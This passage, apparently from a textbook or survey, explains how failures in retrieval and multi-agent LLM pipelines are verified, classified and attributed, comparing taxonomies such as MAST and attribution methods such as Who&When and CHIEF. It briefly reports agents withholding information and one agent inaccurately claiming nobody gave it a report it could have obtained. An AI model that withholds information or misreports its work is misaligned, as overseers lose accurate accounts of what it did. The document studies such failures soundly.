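Another case shows the difference between detecting an error and correcting it. The model was checking the claim that Labor Day is incapable of honoring workers' contributions. It found a sentence that contradicted the claim and correctly reasoned that the claim was false, but entered "supported" as its verdict. A rule detected that no passage supported this verdict and changed it to "not enough information", which was also wrong. An experienced navigator might have recognized the slip and restored the intended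 verdict.

Checking also takes time and computation. According to *SoK*, checking roughly doubles the time to produce an answer if the system has to finish a draft before looking for evidence against it. Pavlíček and colleagues found that procedures that let the model decide what to search for next used two to nine times as many model calls as a single search, with no consistent gain in accuracy.

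*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) proposes using the extra computation to have one component look through a solution for anything that might be wrong and another check each suspected error. The idea is that checking a specific suspicion is easier than finding an unspecified error. In the dose example, the first component might suggest that a newer guideline exists, but the second could confirm this only if it had access to the store.

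The draft itself can also mislead a verifier. Niwa and colleagues tested each model on claims alone and on the same claims accompanied by the question and full answer they came from. They told the models to use this context only to work out what the claim referred to. Even when the prompt included the passage that settled the claim, adding the context raised the share of claims that LLM-jp-4 labeled "supported" from 54% to 93%. Human annotators judged about 53% of the claims to be supported.

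The same context reduced LLM-jp-4's macro-F1 from 0.741 to 0.370, and the other three open models had similar losses. GPT-5.1's score fell only from 0.776 to 0.714, and Sonnet 5's from 0.761 to 0.750. The problem seems much smaller in stronger models, although the study included only two of them.

A developer could avoid this influence by having the verifier answer the doctor's question before it receives the draft, and then using a program to compare the two answers. In the dose example, though, a verifier with the same five passages would probably also write "10 mg". The program would report that two components had reached the same answer separately, and the doctor might trust the wrong dose more than without a verifier.

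## Classifying pipeline failures

In the dose example, the reranker drops the correction, the generator writes "10 mg", and the verifier approves it. A team with hundreds of wrong answers like this one will want to sort them into types to decide what to repair first. A failure taxonomy is a set of these types, with rules for assigning them.

The designers of a failure classification have to choose what to sort by, such as the component, the symptom, the stage of the run in which the problem arose, or the interaction between components that broke down. The dose example belongs under "reranker" in a classification by component and under "outdated answer" in one by symptom.

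They also have to decide whether one run can have several labels. If each run gets only one, the counts add up to the number of failures, but the record leaves out the verifier's mistake. Allowing several labels means both errors are recorded, but someone still has to work out which one to fix.

### Taxonomies for retrieval pipelines

*Seven Failure Points When Engineering a Retrieval Augmented Generation System* (Barnett, Kurniawan and colleagues, 2024) gives an early list of failures, based on experience building three RAG systems. One helped researchers review papers, one answered students' questions about a course, and one answered biomedical questions. We can match the seven failure points to components.

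| Failure point | What happens | Component |
|---|---|---|
| Missing content | No document contains the answer, but the system answers anyway | Document store and generator |
| Missed the top-ranked documents | The right document ranks below the cut-off | Retriever or reranker |
| Not in context | The system retrieves the right document but leaves it out of the prompt | Whatever selects text for the prompt |
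| Not extracted | The answer is in the prompt, but the generator misses it | Generator |
| Wrong format | The generator ignores an instruction to write, say, a table | Generator |
| Incorrect specificity | The answer is too general or too detailed | Generator |
| Incomplete | The answer omits information that was in the prompt | Generator |

The list mixes two ways of classifying failures. The first four points identify where the information stopped, and the last three describe what is wrong with the answer. None of them covers a verifier.

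*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors more consistently by stage. It divides 16 types of error among chunking (cutting documents into passages), retrieval, reranking and generation. The researchers examined 406 answers that a language model had marked wrong and confirmed 377 as errors. For each, they chose the earliest stage that had gone wrong, then one or more error types within that stage. This rule suits repair work, because an early error often causes later ones.

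They also wrote a program that assigns the stage automatically, working backward from the answer. If the prompt contained enough of the evidence, the program attributes the error to the generator. If not, it checks whether the reranker lost evidence that the retriever had found, and then chooses between retrieval and chunking. The program chose the same stage as the human annotators 57.8% of the time and the same type 40.3% of the time. Of the 46 errors that people had attributed to reranking, it assigned only 22 to that stage. It also requires the right passages to be identified in advance, as they are for test questions, so it can't classify errors on a new question from a doctor.

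### MAST

The best-known failure taxonomy for multi-agent systems is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* Six experts read 150 traces, averaging over 15,000 lines each, from five systems. They started without a predefined list of failures, noted what went wrong, compared cases, and continued until they found no new kinds of failure in further traces.

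Three annotators then labeled five traces at a time, discussed their disagreements, and revised the definitions. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance).

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The annotators reached 0.88 after three rounds. People reached 0.79 on two systems that were not used to develop the taxonomy. OpenAI's o1 model, given the definitions and some examples, reached 0.77 with the experts and labeled all 1,642 traces from seven systems.

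| Category | Failure modes and their shares |
|---|---|
| System design issues | Disobeying the task specification (11.8%), disobeying the role specification (1.5%), repeating steps (15.7%), losing conversation history (2.8%), not recognizing when to stop (12.4%) |
| Inter-agent misalignment | Resetting the conversation (2.2%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), drifting from the task (7.4%), withholding information (0.85%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%) |
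| Task verification | Stopping too early (6.2%), missing or incomplete verification (8.2%), incorrect verification (9.1%) |

A trace can have several labels. The percentages add up to 100, so they must be shares of all labels, not of traces.

A failure in which one agent had information that another lacked can fit any of four modes. The first agent may withhold the information, the second may ignore it or fail to ask for it, or the system may lose the part of the conversation that contained it. In one trace, an agent with access to a phone service didn't tell its supervisor what format a username had to take. The supervisor never asked, and the logins kept failing. Cemri and colleagues warn that withholding, ignoring and losing history can look the same to an outside observer.

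Together these four modes account for about 12% of the labels, and withholding for less than 1%. These figures don't show that pipelines rarely lose information, because about half of the traces came from small programming tasks, such as writing a chess game, in which agents seldom start with different facts. Annotators also can't recognize withholding unless they notice that some agent had the missing fact.

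### Taxonomies from 2026

Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues (*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?*, 2026) studied agents that start with different facts. Each agent worked for a different person or organization and had private documents and tools. They derived 20 failure modes from more than 2,500 runs with recent models, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The four categories of failure are finding and using other agents, keeping records consistent, verifying claims, and acting faithfully for one's own side.

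Several of these failure modes resemble the invented cases. In one run, an agent reported that it had not reviewed an expert's report because nobody had provided it, although it could have contacted another agent that had the report. Shekkizhar and colleagues also found no run in which an agent checked another agent's factual claim against a source. They used automatic tagging, and people checked the most consequential tags. They make claims about which failures occur but not how often.

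Li, Bahsoon and Chen (2026), in *Why Agentic Workflows Fail*, cover a wider range of systems, including single agents that use tools. They collected 397 failures from research papers and 1,196 from GitHub, a site where programmers share code and report bugs. They label each failure by its source, its specific type (one of 65), the stage of the run, and the capability involved, such as reasoning or carrying out actions. For example, the source of a failed tool call is the agent if the agent made up an argument, but is outside the agent if the service was down.

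Two people independently labeled a sample of 150 GitHub failures, and their agreement (kappa) was 0.71 for source, 0.69 for stage, 0.67 for capability and 0.65 for type. In pilot work, before the team refined its rules, agreement was only 0.3 to 0.4. When Li and colleagues mapped their types onto MAST, 63% of the GitHub failures had no counterpart, mostly because MAST has few categories for faults in tools and outside services. MAST does, however, make finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

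### The dose example under five schemes

The table compares the five taxonomies and gives the most natural label for the dose example in each.

| Taxonomy | What gets a label | Main basis for sorting | Dose example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barnett and colleagues | A wrong answer | Place in the pipeline, then symptom | Not in context |
| Leung and colleagues | A wrong answer | Earliest faulty stage | Reranking: low recall |
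| MAST | A whole run, with several labels allowed | What agents did wrong | Incomplete or incorrect verification |
| Li and colleagues | One fault within a run | Source, type, stage and capability | Mixed source, during execution |
| Shekkizhar and colleagues | An interaction between agents | The function that broke down | Closest to relying on unchecked evidence |

The first two schemes lead an engineer to the step that dropped the correction, while MAST leads to the verifier. MAST's failure modes describe agents that converse and act, so "withholding information" is a poor fit for a reranker that only returns scores. The verifier did check the draft, but only against the same five passages, and annotators could reasonably disagree about whether to label this incomplete or incorrect verification.

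Under the scheme of Li and colleagues, the source of the failure depends on whether the reranker that lost the correction counts as part of the agent or as an outside tool. "Mixed" seems the best label, because nobody had marked the old guideline as obsolete and no component checked for a newer one. Leung and colleagues exclude faults in the documents themselves, so their scheme cannot record that the guideline was unmarked.

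The five labels therefore mean different things. An engineer using MAST might improve the verifier, while one using Leung and colleagues' scheme might have the reranker pass on more passages. Either repair could work, but the improved verifier would need to be able to search the store.

### Sender, receiver or interface

Suppose the reranker had kept both the correction and the old guideline, but the prompt template had no place for dates. The generator receives one passage that gives 10 mg and another that gives 5 mg, with nothing to show which is newer, and picks 10 mg. The store had the dates and the generator would have used them, but they were lost in the interface between the two, so it makes little sense to fault either the sender or the receiver.

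MAST has no obvious label for this failure. It treats withholding information as the sender's failure and ignoring input as the receiver's, and even its modes for system design issues mostly describe what agents do. Leung and colleagues' program would find the correction in the prompt and attribute the error to the generator, so an engineer might replace the model when adding a date to the template would have been enough. Barnett and colleagues would classify the failure as "not extracted", a category that explicitly includes contradictory passages. They also report that adding file names and passage numbers to the prompt helped their course assistant find the right information.

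Li and colleagues use the label "mixed" for joint responsibility, such as when a tool returns a malformed reply and the agent fails to check it. They also use it when the evidence doesn't favor one source, yet only ten of the 1,196 GitHub failures received it. The number may be low partly because they split each report into single faults before labeling, which could separate the two halves of a joint failure.

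Shekkizhar and colleagues come closest to recognizing the interface. They observe that a fact can appear in a message between two agents but not in the records either agent files, because nothing in the protocol reconciles the messages with the records. They also identify which part of the system should be repaired for each failure mode.

It would help to record where the loss occurred separately from the possible repairs. In the original dose example, the loss occurred at the reranker, but there are at least three places to fix it. The reranker could pass on more passages, the generator could search again, or the message format could require a field for newer documents. A single label for the responsible party hides that choice. A failure type also doesn't identify the step that made the run fail, which is a separate problem with its own dataset, Who&When.

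### How far to trust the labels

The frequencies depend heavily on which systems the researchers sampled. When ChatDev, a simulated software company made of agents, ran on the small CodeLlama model, 46 of 100 traces showed lost conversation history. With a larger Qwen model, only one did. Faults in outside tools and services made up 26.3% of the failures from GitHub but 2.8% of those from research papers, perhaps because programmers report what they can see breaking. Neither set of figures is a sound basis for a hospital to predict how its own pipeline will fail.

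The list of types seems to generalize better than the frequencies. Li and colleagues finalized their taxonomy and then applied it to 69 failures from later papers, 68 of which fitted an existing type. But the taxonomy has 65 types, some of them deliberately general, which makes it easier for a failure to fit one.

High agreement is also partly a product of the method. The MAST annotators revised their definitions until they agreed, and their score of 0.88 comes from a few traces they labeled during those revisions. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (2026) automates this process. Four language models label traces, and a program edits the taxonomy until the models' average kappa reaches 0.75 or five rounds have passed. Agreement on fresh traces is better evidence that other people can apply the definitions, so MAST's 0.79 on new systems is more informative than its 0.88.

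Other recent results are less encouraging. In *BenchTrace* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled failures in six tasks, and their kappas for the type of failure ranged from 0.23 to 0.64, even though the comparison covered only failures that both models had located in roughly the same steps. *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason* (2026) compares an automatic inspector with native speakers of 11 languages. They agreed almost perfectly on which answers were wrong, with a kappa of 0.93. On whether a wrong answer showed one particular type of reasoning failure, they agreed 50.7% of the time, when chance alone would give 45.7%:

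(0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457) ≈ 0.09.

That experiment was about reasoning, not pipelines, and the inspector may have been unusual. But it shows that a model can be very good at detecting wrong answers and still be nearly useless at explaining them.

Some types of failure are also easier to judge than others. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts labeled 50 of 800 runs in which agents carried out research tasks. Failures that left concrete evidence, such as code that contradicted the report, were easier to judge than failures of judgment, and the researchers treat their results on the second kind as less certain. Lost passages should be easier to detect, since a trace shows exactly what entered each prompt.

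Labels can also change meaning when other papers reuse them. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) applies MAST to three cases and finds that one fits no mode well. It suggests that the closest is mode 2.4, which it describes as agents interpreting the same target differently, although in MAST mode 2.4 is withholding information.

### Whether labels lead to repairs

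A label can be accurate without identifying what caused the failure. Cemri and colleagues found incorrect verification in 25% of ChatDev's failed runs but also in 20% of its successful ones. They consider withholding information more serious because it appeared almost exclusively in failed runs, but the percentages in their comparison suggest that it appeared in just one failed run of ChatDev and one of MetaGPT, a similar system. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) uses a larger comparison, labeling 500 successful debates between agents without telling the annotating model the outcome, to show which errors are more common in failed debates.

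The more practical test is whether fixing a labeled problem raises success. Cemri and colleagues tried this with ChatDev on 32 programming tasks. They had noticed agents ending discussions too early, so they rewrote the prompts to let only the senior agent end a conversation and to make the verifiers check more edge cases. Success rose from 25.0% to 34.4%, or three more tasks. A different arrangement, in which work continued until a senior agent confirmed that it satisfied every review, reached 40.6%, five more tasks than the original. On a second, easier set of tasks, the gains were under two percentage points.

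They also changed a system that solves mathematics problems. With GPT-4, better prompts raised accuracy from 84.75% to 89.75%, but a new division of roles that included a verifier made no significant difference. With GPT-4o, each change raised accuracy by nearly five points. Redesigning a system can therefore help without changing the model. But each redesign changed several things at once, so we cannot attribute the improvement to fixing any one failure mode.

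Leung and colleagues ran a much larger test, with 3,108 questions. Their program's labels pointed to passages cut in the wrong places and relevant passages that never reached the generator, so they cut documents at sentence boundaries and sent the generator more passages. The share of correct answers rose from 73.3% to 82.8%.

| Stage the program held responsible | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|
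| Chunking | 239 | 88 |
| Retrieval | 262 | 130 |
| Reranking | 59 | 28 |
| Generation | 272 | 288 |

Errors decreased in the stages that the engineers had worked on, as we would expect if the labels were useful. Generation errors rose slightly, probably because some questions that used to fail at an earlier stage now reached the generator and failed there. But the engineers diagnosed and tested the pipeline on the same questions, and retrieving more passages is a common remedy they might have tried without any labels.

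Li and colleagues looked for fixes in 50 of their GitHub cases and found them in 17. Programmers had fixed all ten failures with a source outside the agent by changing something other than the agent, and four of the seven agent failures by changing the agent. The labels therefore matched the place of repair in 14 of the 17 cases. Li and colleagues have not yet tested whether engineers who receive such labels repair systems better than engineers who see only the symptoms.

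## Attributing a failure to a component and a step

In the dose example, the reranker drops the correction and the verifier approves the wrong dose. Labels for types of failure can describe both errors, but an engineer may also want to know which one made the answer wrong. **Failure attribution** means finding the component and step responsible for a failure.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, proposed a definition that much later work has adopted. Let τ be a run, and let Z(τ) be 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds. Suppose a component makes a mistake at some step. We replace that action with a correct one, leave the earlier steps alone, and adjust the later steps "to ensure correctness". If τ′ is the resulting run, the mistake is a **decisive error** when

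Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ′) = 0,

so correcting it would have turned the failure into a success. A run can contain several decisive errors, and the definition treats the earliest as the cause.

### The Who&When dataset

Zhang and colleagues built a dataset called Who&When to test whether language models can find decisive errors. It has logs of 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions that require searching the web, reading files and combining what they find. An algorithm assembled 126 of the systems, one for each question, and their logs have 5 to 10 steps. The other 58 logs come from Magentic-One, a hand-designed system, and some are 130 steps long.

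Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labeling the agent and the step responsible for each failure. They were unsure about 15–30% of their labels and settled these by discussion. They read the logs to judge what a correction would have achieved, but did not rerun the systems.

The experts' guidelines also differ from the formal definition. The experts first chose the agent that had made the most serious mistake, then looked for the responsible step among that agent's actions. They could therefore miss an earlier decisive error by another agent. If no agent had made an obvious mistake, they still had to choose an agent.

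Zhang and colleagues then had GPT-4o do the same job with three methods. In the *all-at-once* method, the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step. In the *step-by-step* method, it reads the log one step at a time and stops at the first step it labels a mistake. In *binary search*, it picks which half of the log contains the error, then repeats this on that half until one step remains. The table averages the results with and without access to the correct answer to the original question.

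| Method | Right agent, generated systems | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated systems | Right step, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| All-at-once | 52.7% | 54.3% | 13.0% | 4.4% |
| Step-by-step | 30.6% | 33.6% | 20.4% | 7.9% |
| Binary search | 37.1% | 44.0% | 20.3% | 6.9% |

Averaged over the two groups of systems, the all-at-once method was best at identifying the agent (53.5%), and the step-by-step method was best at identifying the step (14.2%). Random choice would have found the right step 11.6% of the time, so the step-by-step method was barely better than guessing.

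On the Magentic-One logs, the all-at-once method chose a step within five of the right one 43% of the time. But on the longest logs, all three methods almost never chose the exact step.

The methods were more useful for counting failures across many runs. All three agreed with the experts that Magentic-One's web-browsing agent caused the most failures. A method that is often wrong about single runs may therefore still help a team decide which component to work on. This result comes from one system, though, and more runs would not correct a method that consistently blamed the wrong component.

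### Newer methods

Rerunning the system can improve on reading a log. In *AgenTracer*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) used reruns to produce training data. They gave a language model a failed run and the right answer, and had it propose a small correction to the first step. They then reran everything after that step. If the run still failed, they tried the second step, and so on until a correction led to success. They also inserted errors into successful runs and kept the runs that failed as a result. The two methods produced more than 2,000 labeled failures, which they used to train a model with 8 billion parameters.

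Reruns bring a problem of their own, because agents do not behave the same way every time. Suppose a system succeeds in 20% of its reruns by luck, whatever we change. If the first four steps contain no decisive error, the chance that this procedure nevertheless stops at one of them is

1 − 0.8⁴ = 0.59.

The published procedure makes one rerun per step. Rerunning the system several times without any correction would show how often it succeeds by luck.

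Spectrum analysis makes use of the variation between runs. It comes from ordinary software testing, where engineers suspect the parts of a program that run more often in failed tests than in successful ones. One standard score for an action is

f / √((f + m)(f + s)),

where f is the number of failed runs that contain the action, m the number of failed runs without it, and s the number of successful runs with it. Suppose a pipeline rewords the doctor's question differently each time, and six of ten runs fail. The reranker drops the correction in all six failures and in one success, where another passage happens to give the new dose. Its score is 6/√(6 × 7), or 0.93. The verifier approves the answer in all ten runs, so its approval scores only 6/√(6 × 10), or 0.77.

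Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, adapted this idea to agents in a method called FAMAS. They use a language model to recognize when differently worded log entries describe the same action, and they adjust the score for how active each agent is. The method needs some variation between runs. If the reranker dropped the correction in all ten runs and they all failed, every action common to them would score 1.

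Even with variation, a high score shows only that an action accompanies failure. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey of multi-agent systems, contrasts this kind of evidence with methods that look for causal relationships within a run. *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) describes one such method, a prompt that has a language model infer the hidden reason for an action, propose a correction, and predict what would have happened next.

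*From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a more elaborate design called CHIEF. A language model divides the log into subtasks and draws a graph of which steps supplied information to which others. It describes what each subtask should have achieved, then works backward through the subtasks that fell short. For each suspect step, it checks whether the error began there or came from an earlier step, and whether the system later recovered. CHIEF never reruns the system, so it only predicts what a correction would have done.

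The table compares these methods on Who&When, with the right answer available to each. We calculated the last column from the other two columns of step results.

| Method | Right agent, generated systems | Right agent, Magentic-One | Right step, generated systems | Right step, Magentic-One | Right step, all 184 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 29.1% | 12.0% | 19.1% | 4.2% | 14.4% |
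| All-at-once | 61.1% | 50.0% | 13.5% | 5.2% | 10.9% |
| FAMAS | 55.6% | 62.1% | 23.8% | 41.4% | 29.3% |
| AgenTracer | 69.6% | 69.1% | 42.9% | 20.7% | 35.9% |
| CHIEF | 76.8% | 77.6% | 52.0% | 29.3% | 44.8% |

The gains over the original methods are large, but the ranking of the newer ones is less certain. Wang and colleagues took some of the results for competing methods from earlier papers, and the methods use different language models. FAMAS identified the correct step in only seven more of the 58 Magentic-One runs than CHIEF did, and it used about eight times as many tokens.

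To divide a log into subtasks, CHIEF also used worked solutions to other questions from the two benchmarks that Who&When took its questions from. A new pipeline might not have such solutions. All the models in this comparison date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may do better.

### What complete traces add

The Who&When logs record what each agent produced but not what it received. If the pipeline in the dose example kept this kind of log, an investigator who read "10 mg" could not tell whether the generator had ignored the correction or never received it. According to *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, this missing information makes at least 21% of the Who&When failures impossible to attribute reliably.

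Researchers collected 220 failed runs with complete traces from three systems and had a language model look for the agent and step responsible for each failure, with and without the inputs and the system description.

| What the model could read or do | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Complete trace | 66% | 30% |
| Complete trace, with reruns | 67% | 33% |

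Complete traces helped much more than reruns did, and recording an input usually takes fewer resources than running the system again. Even with both, the model identified the wrong step two times out of three. In Magentic-One, it found only 8% of the decisive errors in the first third of a run, compared with 52% in the last third. The effects of an early mistake in planning may not appear until many steps later.

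A complete trace can also be too much to read. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that accuracy depends on how a trace is organized and searched, as well as on the model that reads it. CHIEF's results suggest that organization alone is not enough. When Wang and colleagues gave a model the graph without the procedure for working backward through it, the model identified more of the right steps in the Magentic-One logs, but its accuracy in identifying the agent fell from 50% to 38%.

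### Whether several answers can be right

All these scores rely on the assumption that each failure has one right answer. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) disputes this. Three experts independently read 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had contributed to the failure. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked the remaining 56.1%.

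Some of this disagreement comes from different ideas about how to do the task. If an agent starts by writing code, an expert who would have searched the web first may count this as a mistake, while another may consider it reasonable. The researchers therefore rank steps by how many experts marked them, and score a model from 0 to 1 by how well its own ranking matches. On logs from Magentic-One, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 and a random ranking scored 0.13. On logs from automatically assembled systems, the scores were 0.79 and 0.31.

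In and colleagues conclude that language models are good at failure attribution and that earlier benchmarks understated their ability. The first claim is too strong. A ranking can score respectably without putting the right step first, so these figures do not contradict the low accuracies on Who&When. Disagreement among experts also doesn't show that all of them were correct, since one expert may overlook a mistake in a long log that the other two noticed.

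People also agree more when they have a rule to apply. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, experts had to choose one step per run, and their agreement before any discussion, corrected for chance, was 0.64. That leaves plenty of room for error in the labels, but some failures do have several right answers because more than one correction would have prevented them.

### The definition applied to the dose example

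The dose example is a failure of this kind. If the reranker had kept the correction, the generator would presumably have written "5 mg". A verifier that searched the store for newer guidance could also have found the correction and sent the draft back with it. Either change would have been enough. Under the definition, the reranker is the cause because it acted before the verifier.

This result depends on what we mean by a correct action. The reranker and the verifier may both have done their assigned tasks well. If that makes their actions correct, the run may contain no mistake, and therefore no decisive error. But if an action is correct only when it leads to the right dose, both components made a mistake. AgenTracer's labels are closer to the second standard, because the model that proposes corrections already has the right answer.

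Even the reranker may not be the earliest cause. If the retriever had left out the obsolete guideline, the reranker would have had room for another passage and might have kept the correction. Whether the retriever made a mistake depends on whether anyone expected it to filter documents by date.

Now suppose that the generator would have ignored the correction even with the passage in its prompt. Repairing only the reranker or only the verifier would not help, because the generator would still write "10 mg". Repairing only the generator would not help either, because it still would not have the correction. If we reran the pipeline after each repair, as AgenTracer does, we would find no decisive error.

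Under the original definition, the reranker is still at fault, because the later steps are adjusted to be correct, and a correct generator would use the correction. Taken literally, though, this definition nearly always blames the first mistake in the log, even a harmless detour, because a run will nearly always succeed if everything after the repaired mistake goes right. Rerunning the later steps as they would really have gone avoids this problem, but sometimes finds no single cause.

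*Seeing the Whole Elephant* uses a different rule, attributing a failure to the earliest step at which it became inevitable. Under this rule, a verifier that misses a mistake it was supposed to catch is responsible for the failure, because the system could still have recovered until then. In the dose example, the verifier would be responsible if its job included checking for outdated guidance. But it had no way to find the correction, so the failure could equally be said to have become inevitable when the reranker dropped the correction. Two datasets could therefore label the same run differently without either containing a labeling error.

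### Degrees of responsibility

Choosing a single cause discards information when several components contributed. In *Responsibility and Blame* (2004), the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern propose a measure for such cases. The **degree of responsibility** of a cause is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other things we would have to change before the outcome depended on that cause alone. If something is not a cause at all, its degree is 0.

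If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, for example, any of the six supporters could have changed the result by switching their vote, so k is 0 and each has a degree of responsibility of 1. If the candidate wins by 11 to 0, five other voters would have to switch before any one person's vote mattered, so k is 5 and each voter's degree is 1/6.

In the dose example, repairing either the reranker or the verifier alone would have changed the answer, so each has a degree of responsibility of 1. The degrees are not shares of a total, so two components can each be fully responsible. If the generator would have ignored the correction, a successful repair would have to include both the generator and one of the other two components. Then k is 1 for all three, and each has a degree of 1/2.

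*Automatic Failure Attribution and Critical Step Prediction Method for Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) uses another measure, the *Shapley value*, which does divide a total among the components. We imagine repairing the components one at a time, in every possible order. A component's Shapley value is the fraction of those orders in which its repair is the one that makes the run succeed. The table compares the two measures.

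| Case | Measure | Reranker | Verifier | Generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generator would use the correction | Degree of responsibility | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Generator would use the correction | Shapley value | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Generator would ignore the correction | Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Generator would ignore the correction | Shapley value | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2/3 |

In the second case, the generator gets most of the Shapley value because no combination of repairs works without repairing it, while repairs to the reranker and the verifier are interchangeable. This is useful to an engineer planning repairs, but it seems odd as a judgment of what happened in the run, because the generator never received the correction and so could not have ignored it.

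Both measures also depend on how the system combines its components' outputs. Suppose three verifiers approve the wrong dose, which the generator would have corrected if they had blocked it. If one objection is enough to block an answer, each verifier has a degree of 1. If two are needed, each has a degree of 1/2, although the verifiers made the same mistake in both cases.

### Whether every failure has a responsible component

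The failure in the interaction example is harder to attribute. Every stored entry is correct. The orchestrator also follows its instructions reasonably if it skips the product index because the index's description, "finds products by name", doesn't mention ingredients. An annotator using the Who&When guidelines would still have to name an agent, so a dataset built this way cannot show how often no component is responsible for a failure.

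Accident researchers have a similar dispute about **situation awareness**. Mica Endsley's standard definition of the term is perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Investigators often explain an accident by saying that a pilot or operator lost situation awareness. Since 2006, Neville Stanton and colleagues have drawn on Hutchins's work to argue that awareness is distributed across people and equipment. On their view, each part of a system holds different information, and the system works when the right information passes between the parts at the right time.

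In 2016 Paul Salmon, Guy Walker and Stanton applied this view to Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people aboard. Ice had blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilot flying raised the nose until the wings stalled. According to the official French investigation, the stall warning stopped when the measured speed became so low that the computers rejected the data. It could then start again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose. The airplane also measured the angle of the air meeting the wings, which would have revealed the stall, but did not show it to the pilots. Salmon and colleagues concluded that the whole system, not just the pilots, had lost awareness.

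Endsley objects that only people can be aware of anything, since an instrument can hold or display data but can't understand it. She also rejects the charge that studying individual awareness means blaming individuals, because her model includes displays, automation and workload among the things that shape awareness. Another safety researcher, Sidney Dekker, is suspicious of the idea of "losing" awareness, because investigators who use it often judge people against what was learned only after the accident.

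Endsley seems right that a sensor is not aware of a stall, and by the same standard the document store was not aware of the new dose. But Stanton and colleagues' practical advice still holds, because we can ask where information should have passed without saying that equipment is aware of it. In the interaction example, this question leads to the description of the index, which omitted the index's purpose. An investigator following Endsley could find the same omission by asking what information the orchestrator needed and why it did not have it.

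Dekker's warning applies to both approaches and to decisive errors. Someone who knows the right dose can easily see that the reranker should have kept the correction. We can avoid this hindsight by asking what a component could have done with its inputs and instructions. By that standard, some failures occur even though no component did its job badly, but they still have causes that someone could change.

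### Cause, blame and the best place to repair

Chockler and Halpern separate responsibility from blame. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner. Only one has a live bullet, and none of them knows which. The one with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death, and the others have 0. Each marksman's **degree of blame** is their expected responsibility given what they knew before firing, which is 1/10 for all ten.

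This kind of blame requires someone with expectations about the consequences of an action. A reranker probably has none, but the developers who limited it to five passages did. Suppose they would be fully responsible if the limit caused a wrong dose. If they had found in testing that this happened in 2% of runs, their degree of blame for a given run would be 0.02. If they had never tested the limit, they might have sincerely expected no harm, and their blame would be zero. To avoid rewarding ignorance, we would have to use the expectations they would have had after reasonable testing.

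Knowing which component caused a failure, or who is to blame for it, may not tell a team where best to repair the pipeline. Suppose a team reviews 40 failures in which a needed correction never reached the answer. The retriever lost the correction in 6 of them, the reranker lost it in 24, and the generator did not use it in 10. A perfect reranker could prevent at most 24 of these failures. A verifier that searched for newer guidance and blocked the draft in 80% of these cases would prevent 32 of the wrong answers, even though it had lost none of the corrections. The team would have to weigh this benefit against the extra search in every run and the correct answers that the verifier might block.

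We can judge an attribution method by whether it leads to successful repairs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues gave AgenTracer's explanations of failures to three multi-agent systems, which then tried the tasks again, for three rounds. Performance improved by 4.8 to 14.2%. A rival method, in which GPT-4.1 critiqued the failed runs, made one of the systems worse. The improvement is encouraging, but the explanations contained advice as well as the name of a step. The researchers could have tested whether the attribution itself helped by giving the systems similar advice about the wrong step.
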